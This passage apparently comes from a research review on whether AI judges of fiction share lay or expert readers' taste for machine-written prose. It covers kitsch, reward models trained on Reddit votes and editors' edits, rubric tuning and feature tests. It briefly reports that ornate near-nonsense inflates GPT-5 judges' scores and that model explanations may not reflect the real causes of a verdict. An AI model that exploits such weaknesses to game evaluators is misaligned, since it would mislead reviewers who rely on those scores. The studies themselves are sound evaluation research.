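The experts' favorites illustrate the disagreement. For the words "petrol, diesel, pump", the human story they rated most creative has the narrator meet the actor Vin Diesel at a gym, learn a better way to lift weights and ask whether he has any siblings named after petrol. The machine story they rated highest is about a rusted pump in an overgrown field, surrounded by sunflowers, with a robin's nest in the nozzle. The human story uses all three words in unexpected senses, as the instructions asked. The machine story is more carefully written, and a reader who associates creativity with atmosphere could reasonably prefer it. Some of the human stories were clearly weak, though. The one the experts rated least creative for the stamp words explains how the narrator learned to post a letter, which the instructions had ruled out.

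### How strongly lay readers prefer machine stories

Other studies have found that lay readers favor machine stories, but usually by a smaller margin. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, 67% of preference ratings went to the machine. The ratings came from 101 people on an online panel, who each compared five pairs of stories of up to about 500 words. The human stories had all won prizes in a flash fiction competition. GPT-4o summarized the premise of each one in fewer than 20 words, then wrote a new story from that summary alone. The result is therefore more impressive than if the human stories had come from casual amateurs, although it rests on ten human stories and one model.

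In August 2026, Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) and Infobae's *Textos de IA o escritos por humanos* (2026) covered a larger study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, published in *Judgment and Decision Making*. In its first experiment, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. Each ChatGPT story matched a human one in theme. Readers rated the ChatGPT stories higher in quality and more absorbing. The researchers also told each reader who had written the story, not always truthfully, and readers gave somewhat higher ratings when they believed a person had written it.

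This study had about 280 readers per story, so the average opinion of each story should be quite precise. But there were only three stories on each side, and one unusually good or bad story could produce the whole difference. More readers can't fix this, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of stories. The study is good evidence that people enjoyed those three ChatGPT stories more, but weaker evidence about machine fiction in general.

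In the comparison by Chakrabarty and colleagues, whose human excerpts came from trained writers, the lay readers' odds ratio of 1.82 for writing quality sounds like a large preference for the machine. In a choice between two excerpts, however, this ratio divides the odds of choosing the machine by the odds of choosing the human, and one is the inverse of the other. If p is the probability of choosing the machine's excerpt,

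odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

so 1.82 means that lay readers chose the machine's excerpt about 57% of the time. The experts' ratio of 0.13 becomes about 27%. Most experts' choices went to the human writers, but more than a quarter did not.

The lay results are fairly consistent, showing a modest preference for machine prose or almost none. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind quiz by *The New York Times* in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages and 54% preferred the machine-written ones. The business students whose ratings Marco and colleagues reanalyzed leaned toward machine prose about as much as Chakrabarty and colleagues' lay readers did, and Tutone and colleagues' readers scored human and machine stories almost equally. The overwhelming lay preference for machine prose in the five-sentence study looks like an exception, probably because its human writers were inexperienced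 and had little space.

The view that judges share popular taste is safest as a claim about which stories most readers prefer. If readers favor machine stories by about 57 to 43, a judge that gives nearly every machine story the higher score agrees with the majority but greatly overstates the preference. Among the studies in this group, only Tutone and colleagues' test included a judge, so the comparison across studies is indirect.

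### Kitsch, ease and ornament

*LLMs Generate Kitsch* offers kitsch as an explanation for why lay readers enjoy machine stories. Philosophers of art use the word for work that looks like art but is made to please as many people as possible. Kitsch relies on stock emotions such as nostalgia or family love, uses familiar forms that the audience can take in without effort, and adds little to what the audience already feels about its subject. The paper argues that training pushes models toward such work, because predicting the next word favors common phrasing and further training on human preferences favors answers that most people like. It also draws on the psychological theory of hedonic fluency, according to which people like things more the more easily they can process them.

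The researchers first asked 60 people which story in each pair was kitschier, without defining the word. The machine story got 50.7% of the votes, almost an even split. But the participants also wrote down what they meant by kitsch. Their definitions fell into four groups, and the votes differed greatly between these groups. In the main study, the 101 participants chose one of the four definitions before reading any stories. The table shows how often readers rated the machine story kitschier, and the estimated probability that a reader enjoyed the machine story more, depending on which story that reader had rated kitschier.

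| What the reader meant by kitsch | Called the machine story kitschier | Enjoyed the machine story more, having called the human one kitschier | Enjoyed the machine story more, having called the machine one kitschier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 85.1% | 50.0% | 63.8% |
| Easy to take in | 70.6% | 52.0% | 80.0% |
| Bad art | 31.8% | 90.7% | 28.6% |
| Niche taste | 42.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

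Readers whose definition of kitsch was close to the philosophers' recognized the machine stories as kitsch and still enjoyed them at least as much as the human ones. Readers who took kitsch to mean "easy to take in" tended to enjoy the machine story more when they called it kitschier. Those who thought of kitsch as bad art mostly applied the word to whichever story they liked less. The definition changed which story people called kitschier, but it had little effect on which one they enjoyed overall. Between about 60% and 72% of ratings in every group favored the machine.

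The study did not directly measure how easy each story was to read, and only 17 people meant "easy to take in". The link between ease and enjoyment therefore rests on readers' own labels, and readers who enjoyed a story may have been more inclined to call it easy. Infobae reports that Weisberg similarly thinks readers in her own study preferred the ChatGPT stories because they were easier to read and absorb.

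The five-sentence study contradicts this. Its machine stories had longer words and sentences than the human ones, and Ismayilzada and colleagues considered them potentially less readable. The lay readers said they recognized human authors by stories that were simple, easier to follow and more enjoyable, and they associated machine authorship with wordiness and pointless adjectives. Yet they rated the machine stories as more creative. The two sets of results may be compatible, because the questions were different and people can find an elaborate story more creative but a plain one more pleasant. Story length could also explain the difference, since a model with 500 words can tell an easy story in ornate language, while a model with five sentences has to fit the ornament into long ones. Either way, "polish" covers at least two qualities, ease and elaboration, and a judge might share the public's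 liking for only one of them.

Chakrabarty and colleagues' second experiment is the best test of whether lay readers like machine habits as such, because the models were trained further on single authors' works, which removed most of those habits. If lay readers had enjoyed the habits, their preference for the machine should have weakened, but it grew. Their odds ratio for writing quality rose from 1.82 to 5.42, which means they chose the machine's excerpt about 70% of the time. The experts' ratio rose from 0.13 to 1.87, or about 58%. Lay readers had been undecided about whether the human or the machine better captured the author's style, but after the further training they chose the machine 80% of the time, and experts chose it 74% of the time.

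The two experiments are not perfectly comparable, because the first covered 50 authors and three models, while the second covered 30 living authors and only GPT-4o. The researchers partly corrected for this by comparing results author by author. With both groups of readers pooled, the machine's share of quality choices rose by a median of 13.4 percentage points, and it rose for 24 of the 30 authors. The training removed bad habits but also gave the model a distinctive voice to imitate, and lay readers may have responded to that voice. Still, the result weakens the idea that lay readers like machine-like prose. They seem to tolerate its habits where experts do not, but to prefer competent prose without them. A judge with the same taste should also score the retrained model's excerpts above the earlier ones, but Chakrabarty and colleagues did not test any judges.

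### One story or hundreds

Readers may also need more than one story to notice what is generic about machine prose. An opening such as "in the heart of a bustling city" becomes tiresome only when story after story uses it. In the five-sentence study, the two experts each read 431 stories, while lay readers rated about 14 each on average. The experts' taste for unusual stories could come from their training or from having seen the same phrase dozens of times, and the study can't separate these explanations. Having lay readers score all 431 stories would help, because if their preference for the machine stories faded as they read, exposure would be the likelier cause.

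A similar difference exists in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study. Based on the published totals, experts made about 51 comparisons each on average, and lay readers about 18. The experts had also written the human excerpts, so they knew the assignment firsthand, though none judged their own work. They had presumably learned similar standards in their writing programs. But the lay readers were not simply careless, since both groups had to justify each choice in two or three sentences that referred to the text.

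Lay readers in other studies had less reason to read closely. Participants in *LLMs Generate Kitsch* could vote before they finished reading. They had up to 5,000 words to read, about 20 minutes' reading at 250 words a minute, and spent an average of 22 minutes on the entire survey, including the instructions and questions. In Sears and Weisberg's first experiment, each reader read one story. First impressions like these are relevant to what someone will enjoy on a website, but less relevant to what they would want to read every week for a year, which these studies didn't test.

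A judge that scores each story separately has no memory of the hundreds of similar stories it has already scored, so it is in the same position as a reader who sees only one. Some of the agreement between judges and lay readers may therefore arise because both evaluate a story without comparing it to similar ones. If so, the agreement could disappear among people who read a lot of machine fiction.

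Experts may also recognize machine writing and mark it down for that reason. The two experts in the five-sentence study were asked to guess the author of the stories they were scoring, and they were right 94% of the time. Their suspicions could easily have affected their scores. But the lay readers guessed correctly 81% of the time and still preferred the machine stories, so recognition alone doesn't produce a low score.

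Chakrabarty and colleagues found that experts chose excerpts less often the more machine-like a detector rated them, but this adds little to their main result. Before the extra training, the detector flagged nearly all the machine excerpts and none of the human ones, so its score was almost equivalent to a label for authorship. The coefficient for writing quality, −2.01, is equivalent to an odds ratio of 0.13, the same as the ratio for machine against human excerpts. The result would be the same whether the experts disliked the prose for its faults or disliked the idea that a machine had written it. The three features of style that the researchers measured, including clichés, together accounted for only 25.4% of the effect.

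Sears and Weisberg's other experiments suggest that recognizing machine-written stories depends more on experience with machine text than on literary experience. They gave 905 adults pairs of stories on the same theme, one written by a human and one by a machine, and asked which was which. Participants were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other, where guessing would give 50%. Those more familiar with AI systems did better, but those who reported more experience with fiction did not. Weisberg compares the machine's style to an author's voice that readers can learn to recognize. If she is right, the gap between experts and lay readers may narrow as the public reads more machine text, and a judge that matches lay readers now would need rechecking.

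It is doubtful that lay readers share a common taste when both texts are competent. Even after the extra training, Chakrabarty and colleagues' lay readers barely agreed on writing quality (a kappa of 0.12), while the experts' agreement rose to 0.67. The researchers had expected lay readers to agree less than experts, since general readers differ in what they enjoy. Lay readers in the five-sentence study were more consistent, probably because the differences between the stories were cruder.

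Some of the variation among readers may be systematic. Marco and colleagues estimated which features of a text went with each reader's preferences and found two broad types of reader. Surface-focused readers, mostly people without literary training, gave weight to readability and rich wording. Holistic readers, mostly experts, gave weight to how themes develop, rhetorical variety and changes in emotion, but some lay readers judged prose much as experts did. Judges that reward vocabulary and penalize unusual stories resemble the surface-focused readers, so they are a reasonable guide to the taste of that part of the public but a poor guide to the rest.

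## The view that better judges and instructions remove the preference

A third group of researchers thinks the preference for machine prose comes from particular judges, their instructions and the examples used to train them. Judges do disagree with one another. The one that Tutone and colleagues tested favored machine stories, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet favored human film plots, but the two read different texts. Testing several judges on the same pairs of texts is more informative.

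### Several judges, the same pairs

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) tests judges with the Writing Quality Benchmark, which combines 4,729 judgments from five datasets. For each judgment, a judge sees a writing instruction and two texts and must pick the text labeled as better. Much of the material is fiction, some is nonfiction, and many of the texts are single paragraphs. Tuhin Chakrabarty also led the separate study of how expert and lay readers judge short excerpts.

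One of the datasets tests the preference for machine prose directly. It contains 280 paragraphs of short fiction from *The New Yorker* by writers such as Alice Munro and Jhumpa Lahiri. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote a version of every paragraph from a summary of its plot and a description of its style. As a judge, GPT-4o picked the original 7.5% of the time. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length before answering, picked it 25.8% and 31.5% of the time. OpenAI's later model o3 picked it 67.7% of the time.

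Adding five worked examples to GPT-4o's prompt also raised its score on these paragraphs from 7.5% to 39.5%, although more examples did not improve its score further on the benchmark as a whole. GPT-4o had written half of the machine versions itself, which may partly explain its low score. No readers compared these paragraphs, and the dataset's labels are based on the assumption that the published original is better. That assumption is reasonable for what expert readers would choose, but less certain for lay readers.

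Chakrabarty and colleagues give the example of a paragraph by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature. It describes a dinner with her father in a smart restaurant in Tours, where the staff treated them with contempt because they had not ordered "à la carte". In the model's version, the narrator calls this "the precise moment when social class became visible to me". The model preferred its own version, praising its concision, emotional depth, imagery and pacing, and found Ernaux's descriptions too literal. It had rewarded the paragraph for stating a theme that Ernaux left to the reader. The researchers chose this single example to make a point, but it shows how a judge can give sensible-sounding reasons for a verdict that few critics would accept.

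The judges without special training averaged between 40.9% (GPT-4o) and 64.3% (o3) across the five datasets, where guessing would score 50%. The spread supports the idea that the preference varies from judge to judge. But even o3, which usually sides with published authors, did worse than chance on one of the other datasets. All the texts in that dataset began as machine drafts, and three professional writers ranked the original and edited versions. o3 agreed with the writers on 41.4% of the pairs.

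### Training a judge on readers' votes

Researchers can also train a judge on readers' choices. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used votes from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, where several people often answer the same prompt and other users vote for the stories they like. If one story gets 80 votes and another gets 20, the pair becomes an example of readers preferring the first.

Raw vote counts are misleading, so the researchers filtered the pairs. They kept only stories with at least ten votes and pairs whose vote counts differed by at least 25%. An older story has had more time to collect votes, so they used a pair only if the more popular story had appeared later. The longer story won in 65.25% of pairs, so a judge could have scored well by always choosing the longer text. The researchers therefore sorted the pairs by difference in length and removed some until longer and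 shorter stories won equally often.

The filtering left 2,480 test pairs with stories averaging 550 words, all posted after January 2, 2023, and 43,827 training pairs from earlier years. To check whether the filtering mattered, the researchers trained a small model on less carefully chosen pairs. Without the rule about posting times, its accuracy on the test pairs leveled off at about 65%, even though it had far more training data. Without the length correction, it reached about 70% and strongly preferred the longer story in most cases.

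The best ordinary judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with Reddit votes on 73.1% of the test pairs of stories. GPT-4.1 agreed on 70.2%, and the smallest open models on 58% to 60%. The researchers wrote six prompts for the judges, including one that listed literary qualities such as imagery and tension and three that asked the judge to predict which story would win more votes. For each family of models, they used the prompt that worked best on 500 training pairs. Prompts improved by automatic tools did worse than the handwritten ones.

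The trained judges reached 78%. The best was a reward model with 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial models. It gives each story a score r, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that the first story wins:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the story that won. If the winner has a score of 2 and the loser a score of 1, the model gave the right result a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31, so training pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and its advantage for judging is that nobody has to define good writing in advance, because the scores only have to predict the votes.

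Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs to see what the voters preferred. Winning stories often had an unexpected twist, wordplay or a clever punchline, while many losing stories felt dry or confusing. The losing stories did not typically have grammatical errors. The voters apparently cared less about polish than the judges in some of the earlier studies did, which may be why training on their votes helped.

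Votes are an imperfect measure of literary quality, though. Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and people vote for social reasons as well as literary ones. Voters could also see how many votes a story already had, unlike the readers in most experiments, who judge blind.

The researchers then tried their reward model on machine-written stories. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and the worst for each prompt. In an online study, 46 people from the United States and Britain compared the two stories, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. They chose the story the model ranked best 57% of the time and the one it ranked worst 41% of the time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices matched theirs no better than chance. The reward model did better than Claude, but the result is modest for a contrast between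 the best and worst of 64 stories. Either the reward model cannot distinguish machine-written stories very well, or the stories were too similar for readers to have a strong preference.

### Training a judge on editors' corrections

Chakrabarty and colleagues trained their own judges on the work of professional editors. They started with LAMP, a collection of 1,282 paragraphs of fiction and nonfiction, each 150 to 400 words long, that language models wrote and expert writers edited. Every paragraph has a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing.

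In one example, the narrator waits in a car for a phone call during heavy rain. The editor cut a phrase about the rain drumming out a rhythm, along with other ornaments, and the score rose from 3.3 to 7.0. A pair like this provides four training examples:

1. The model sees the draft followed by the edited version and must answer that the second is better.
2. It sees the same paragraphs in the opposite order and must answer that the first is better, so it can't learn to prefer a position.
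3. It sees only the draft and must predict a score of 3.3.
4. It sees only the edited version and must predict a score of 7.0.

The 1,000 pairs set aside for training therefore yielded 4,000 examples. The model learns from the comparisons which of two paragraphs is better, and from the scores how good each one is.

The main advantage of edited pairs is that the two paragraphs have the same subject, the same events and most of the same words, so they differ only in what the editor changed. Two stories by different writers may differ in many ways, and a model has to work out which differences mattered to readers. A model could still learn a shortcut from edited pairs, such as favoring shorter paragraphs if editors usually cut more than they added.

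The best version used ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small model that reads text but doesn't write it. It averaged 74.3% on the benchmark, ten points above o3. Editors made about eight changes per paragraph. When the researchers applied these one at a time, the median score rose by 0.2 with each change, although the model was trained only on the unedited drafts and the final versions.

In a further test, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts of literary fiction, nonfiction and marketing copy. Versions of these models trained to edit then produced 20 revisions of each draft, and the trained judge scored them all. Nine professional writers recruited through leading graduate writing programs compared the first draft, a random revision and the revision the judge scored highest. Three writers ranked each set without knowing which text was which. The highest-scored revision had an average rank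 of 1.58, the random revision 2.09 and the first draft 2.26. The order was similar for fiction and for the other kinds of text.

The judge's stronger preferences also matched individual writers' choices more often. When two texts' scores differed by half a point or less, a writer chose the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time. When they differed by more than three points, the figure was 80%.

These results may not extend far beyond edited paragraphs. The models that produced the revisions had learned from the same LAMP edits as the judge, so the test was close to the judge's training. A reward model from this project did no better than guessing on the complete stories in Xia and colleagues' benchmark, so judging a plot is apparently a different skill from judging a paragraph's wording. The trained judge also did no better than chance (51.0%) at predicting which creative texts ordinary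 visitors to a chatbot comparison site preferred. Training on experts' corrections brought its judgments closer to those of experts but, on this evidence, not to those of the public.

### Rewriting the instructions

Training a new judge is not always practical, so researchers have also tried to correct existing judges by changing their instructions. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) developed the most systematic method in *Aligning Autoresearch*. Their main evidence comes from academic papers, not fiction. They removed one section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from a good paper and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. A judge then compared the replacement with the original.

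One study used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both leading models of 2026, as writers and as judges. The judges saw each comparison in both orders and had to reason before choosing. They preferred the machine-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the pairing. Giving them a rubric strengthened the preference. When GPT-5.6 generated criteria for each section, the machine-written text scored higher every time. Better models alone had evidently not removed the preference, at least for academic prose.

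The rubrics failed because they listed the claims, methods and results from the paper that a section should mention. A machine-written section that summarized everything therefore scored well, while the human authors lost points for deliberately leaving most of these details for other parts of the paper.

Li and colleagues set out to find instructions that would produce better rubrics. They call the result expert-aligned rubrics, and the process works like an automated form of trial and error:

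1. A general instruction, called a meta-prompt, tells a model how to write a rubric for any given task.
2. The model writes a rubric for each paper in a small training set, without seeing the missing section.
3. A judge uses the rubric to score the human section and the machine section, and the researchers calculate the gap, which is the human score minus the machine score.
4. Another model reads the meta-prompt, the gap and the examples where the human section lost, and proposes a revision that should widen the gap.
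5. The cycle repeats with the revised meta-prompt, and the researchers keep the best one.

The meta-prompt has a length limit, so the model can't keep adding criteria. It also instructs the model to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells".

In the first experiment, the researchers ran seven rounds with eight papers for training and five for validation. On the validation papers, the gap began at −4.2, meaning the judge strongly favored the machine sections. It became positive in the fourth round and peaked at +2.76. Most of the change came from lower scores for the machine sections, whose average fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the human average rose from 3.4 to 5.0. These averages imply a gap of 2.3, not 2.76. The final rubrics rewarded economy, careful selection of detail and attention to what belongs in the section, and no longer treated omissions as faults.

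Li and colleagues also tuned rubrics for fiction, using public-domain books from Project Gutenberg, some by winners of the Pulitzer and Nobel prizes. A model read a story that stopped in the middle of a scene and had to continue it in the same voice. Since models may have memorized well-known books, the researchers favored less popular works and dropped any passage that a model could reproduce closely. They tuned the rubrics on 52 examples, 20 of them for validation, and tested them on 60 others.

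With GPT-5.6 as the judge and the score for human continuations fixed at 10, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 5, scored 6.8. GPT-5.6's own continuations scored 4.4, so the judge did not rate its own work highly when it followed the rubrics. This is encouraging, but the percentages for pairwise verdicts apply only to academic papers, and untuned judges may not favor machine fiction by the same amount.

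The tuned rubrics also did not work for every judge. The smaller model Qwen3.5-27B still scored the machine's stories 0.55 points above the human ones, while the stronger judges favored the human stories. Anyone who reuses a rubric with a cheaper judge would therefore need to test it again. The results depended on which model revised the meta-prompt, too. For the paper sections, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 5 found rubrics that favored the human text, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 struggled to do so.

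### Asking narrower questions

Judges appear more reliable when the questions have fairly clear answers. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, used Google's Gemma 3 12B to label stories while training a model to write more varied ones. On a test set of 100 machine-written stories, the judge agreed with human labels 89.86% of the time, while readers agreed with each other 91.63% of the time.

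The labels covered seven properties. Four concerned basic quality: whether the story followed its prompt, reached an ending, made sense and avoided comments to the user such as "Here is your story". The other three were genre, tone and style, where style meant whether description, action or dialogue dominated. On the four quality labels, the judge agreed with readers 93.23% of the time, and readers agreed with each other 96.73% of the time. On genre, tone and style, the judge agreed with readers 85.37% of the time, and readers agreed with each other 84.83% of the time.

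The small difference between the judge and the readers is less impressive than it looks, because these are raw agreement rates. Nearly all the models in the study followed the prompt in at least 98% of their stories, so a judge that always answered yes would usually agree with a reader. Cohen's kappa would correct for this. The check also included no human-written stories, and none of the labels concerned originality or literary merit. The check is evidence that a small judge can sort machine stories by genre and catch unfinished ones, but it doesn't test whether the judge has good taste or favors machine prose.

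### Quality or authorship

The main objection to retraining judges is that if the human text wins every training pair, a judge can succeed by recognizing machine writing and marking it down, without learning anything about quality. It would then seem to have lost its preference for machine prose but would actually have acquired the opposite preference. Xia and colleagues encountered something like this when they first trained a model on human stories paired with machine ones, before developing StoryReward.

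Li and colleagues' method is open to this objection because it selects rubrics that score human text above machine text. The request to avoid superficial tells helps only if the model writing the instructions follows it. People can at least read the rubrics and see what they reward. Edited pairs are less open to the objection because both versions are largely machine-written, but the better version is always the one a person has edited.

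For comparison, Chakrabarty and colleagues tested Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text with no training in literary quality, on their benchmark. The table shows how often each system picked the text labeled as better. The Llama judge is a larger model that the researchers trained on the same edits, with written explanations added to the examples.

| Pairs | GPT-4o with five examples | o3 | Pangram detector | Trained ModernBERT judge | Trained Llama judge |
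|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* author against machine version | 39.5% | 67.7% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| *New Yorker* stories and machine versions, ranked by experts | 68.8% | 85.4% | 72.6% | 80.6% | 80.5% |
| Machine drafts and edited versions, ranked by experts | 40.3% | 41.4% | 56.5% | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Published author against student imitator | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.3% | 67.3% | 43.0% |
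| Two machine texts, chosen by website visitors | 55.5% | 59.6% | 48.4% | 51.0% | 52.8% |
| Average of the five | 54.3% | 64.3% | 65.0% | 74.3% | 70.2% |

The detector averages slightly higher than o3, although it does not measure writing quality, because it scores perfectly on the first row. It is close to chance wherever both texts have the same kind of author. The first row also inflates the apparent benefit of training. Without that row, the trained ModernBERT judge averages 67.9% and o3 averages 63.5%, so the trained judge's lead falls from ten points to about four.

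Pairs of human texts help show whether a judge can assess quality, because it can't choose the better text by detecting which one a machine wrote. In the benchmark, students from graduate writing programs imitated paragraphs by authors such as Haruki Murakami and Zadie Smith, and the original counts as the better text. The ModernBERT judge chose the original 67.3% of the time, well above chance for 150 pairs. It had therefore learned something beyond detection, but o3 and GPT-4o with five examples did equally well without its training. The Llama judge did worse than chance here after a perfect score on the first row, as expected if it relied heavily on signs of machine authorship.

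Pairs of machine texts offer a similar check. Both trained judges did far better than the detector at comparing machine drafts with their edited versions, though humans had edited some of those versions. The experiment with nine professional writers is a cleaner test because only models had revised the drafts. A detector would have had little basis for choosing between versions, but the writers tended to agree with the judge.

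In a third kind of test, Li and colleagues varied the quality of the human text. They used their tuned rubrics to compare academic papers of high, medium and low writing quality with text by GPT-5.6. The human advantage was 1.39 points for the best papers, 0.95 for the middle group and 0.37 for the weakest. Rubrics that only detected machine text should favor all three groups about equally, so the decline suggests that these rubrics measure quality to some extent. The result is not conclusive, because a detector might show the same decline if the prose of weak papers resembles machine text. Li and colleagues have not reported the same test for fiction.

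LitBench almost entirely avoids the objection because both stories in every pair come from forum users. Some of the later posts could contain machine text, since ChatGPT was already available. A judge trained on these votes has no reason to learn to favor human authorship. For the same reason, its 78% accuracy does not show whether it would compare human and machine stories fairly, and it might still prefer the machine's version of Ernaux's paragraph.

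A harder test would use pairs in which blind readers preferred the machine's text to the human's. A fair judge should choose the machine's text in these pairs, while a detector trained to favor people would choose the human's. Such pairs should be easy to find, since lay readers have often preferred the machine's text. The weakest papers in Li and colleagues' study come closest to this test, and the tuned rubrics still favored the human sections. That verdict can't be checked without readers' opinions of the same pairs.

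## Which features of prose raise a judge's score

Machine-like prose has several distinctive features, and a judge that favors it could be responding to any of them. Complaints center on ornate vocabulary, tidy structure, stock phrasing and uplifting endings. Researchers can test one of these features by adding it to a text or removing it, changing nothing else, and asking both judges and readers for scores. Few have done this, so several entries in the table are marked "untested", which means that no study has varied the feature on its own.

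| Feature | Do judges reward it? | Do readers mind it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ornate vocabulary | GPT-5 models do when someone adds it to plain prose; two other models barely lower their scores when someone removes it | Editors cut it; lay readers give higher scores to stories with larger vocabularies |
| Tidy structure | Untested | Untested |
| Stock phrasing | Untested alone, though judges often prefer drafts that contain it to edited versions | Expert readers do; lay readers seem not to |
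| Uplifting endings | Untested | Untested |

### Ornate vocabulary

Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, ran the most direct test, described in The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report from March 2026. He started from a deliberately plain scene: "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." He rewrote it many times, adding words about the body, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked OpenAI's models to score each version out of 10 for literary quality. The most extreme versions also had mythic words and were nearly meaningless. One began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and ended with photons whispering prayers.

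Heilig found that models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 consistently preferred near-nonsense text, even with their reasoning features turned on. In the *New Yorker* test, by contrast, reasoning models had done better than GPT-4o. When Heilig added nonsense to an argument, the models sometimes evaluated it more favorably and sometimes less favorably.

Heilig's research was not peer-reviewed when AFP reported it, and AFP's article gives no scores, number of trials or reader ratings. The research is evidence that the effect exists but doesn't indicate how large it is. His rewrites also changed several things at once, including word rarity, the number of metaphors and sentence structure. The test has also become harder to repeat, because GPT began to call some of his phrases a "literary experiment" after he published a similar experiment in August 2025. Heilig suspected that someone at OpenAI had adjusted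 the model, but the phrases might also have reached it through newer training data.

Henry Shevlin, associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, who took no part in the research, agreed that such text can "short circuit" a model's judgment. But he doubted that people are very different, since almost all forms of intelligence have blind spots. He worried more about processes with little human oversight, such as journals that use language models to review submissions, because people could exploit the weakness. His comparison with people is plausible, but readers would need to rate the same sentences to test it. Lay readers in the five-sentence study gave higher creativity scores to stories with larger vocabularies, but those stories made sense.

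*What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026) took the opposite approach and removed features from prose that judges already rate highly. Moëll took five famous passages, by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell, and rewrote each by hand in six ways. In the version of Morrison's *Beloved* with simpler vocabulary, for instance, "spiteful" became "mean" and "venom" became "anger". The judges were DeepSeek R1, which scored every version five times, and Qwen's QwQ, which scored each once. The table shows the average drop in score, out of 10, for each change.

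| Change to the passage | DeepSeek R1 | QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Common synonyms replace sophisticated words | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Metaphors and sensory details removed | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Varied sentences become short, uniform ones | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Neutral wording replaces the author's voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Complex sentences broken into fragments | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All changes together | 5.64 | 3.80 |

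Simpler words and fewer images, the two changes closest to removing ornament, lowered scores the least. Changing the shape of the sentences or removing the author's voice lowered them much more. The effects varied widely between authors. With R1, neutral wording lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points and Orwell's by 0.4. QwQ's numbers are less reliable, because they come from a single run in which one evaluation failed, and the combined changes oddly lowered scores less than the loss of voice alone.

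Moëll's results may be consistent with Heilig's. R1 had given the original passages 9 or 10, so their remaining strengths could keep the score high after the vocabulary became plainer. Heilig's scene had no such strengths, and ornate words may have been enough to make it look literary. Alternatively, his rewrites might have scored well because of their sentence structure rather than their vocabulary. The plain scene is three short, simple statements, and Moëll's judges penalized that kind of prose.

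Moëll's choice of famous passages also complicates the result. R1 often recognized such passages and named the author, so it may have scored a simplified passage from *Beloved* higher because it recognized the novel. Moëll thinks this is probably not the whole explanation, because the scores fell sharply when he made all the changes together. But those versions no longer resembled the originals ("The house was bad. It had bad feelings."), so R1 may have stopped recognizing them.

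Readers differ in how they respond to ornate vocabulary. Professional editors cut ornament from machine drafts. In the five-sentence study, lay readers gave higher ratings to text with a larger vocabulary, but expert readers did not. A judge that moderately favors rich wording may therefore agree with lay readers, though one that scores nonsense highly probably does not.

### The reasons judges give

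A reasoning model like R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this reasoning trace appears to explain the score. Moëll used the traces to work out what R1 treats as good writing. He collected 30 texts, five each from the openings of famous novels, magazine journalism, news, blogs, social media and the anonymous forum 4chan. R1 had to sort each text into its group and score it from 1 to 10 on prose, depth, craft, voice and impact. It sorted 24 of the 30 correctly, and two of its mistakes were classifying essays by Joan Didion and George Orwell as literature.

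The gap between the best and worst groups was largest for craft (5.2 points), followed by depth (4.6). It was smallest for voice (3.1), since even a crude forum post can have a distinctive voice. The traces for the top groups used words like "masterful", "precise", "evocative" and "controlled", while those for the bottom groups used "casual", "limited" and "basic". Moëll concludes that R1 rewards visible intention more than plain competence. Clear and accurate news reports got about 6 out of 10, while fiction that took risks with style got 9 or 10. The news reports were harder to read (about twelfth-grade level by a standard formula) than the novels (about seventh-grade), so R1 wasn't simply rewarding difficult prose.

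This preference might help explain why judges like machine fiction. A writer's effort is easy to see in elaborate metaphors and openly stated themes, and harder to see in Annie Ernaux's plain description of a restaurant dinner. But Moëll did not test machine-written stories, so this is speculation. The choice of texts also limits what we can conclude from the criteria. All the fiction was by celebrated novelists, and a wire report is not meant to be literature, so R1 may have learned to tell genres apart instead of ranking writers by how deliberately they write.

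The rewritten passages provide a check on these explanations. In its traces, R1 often praised the precise vocabulary of the best texts, yet simplifying the vocabulary lowered the score by only 0.41 points, so it mattered much less than the traces suggested. R1 also gave great weight to craft, and this explanation has some support, since breaking up the sentences, which is one part of craft, lowered the score considerably. Moëll cites earlier research in which models gave plausible explanations that did not match what had influenced their answers.

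A second reason for caution comes from *The human-authorship halo* (2025), which reports that evaluators judged identical features in opposite ways depending on who was labeled as the text's author. An explanation can therefore describe the text accurately and still justify a verdict that something else caused. A judge's stated reason is useful as a hypothesis, which researchers can test by changing the feature and scoring the text again.

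### Tidy structure

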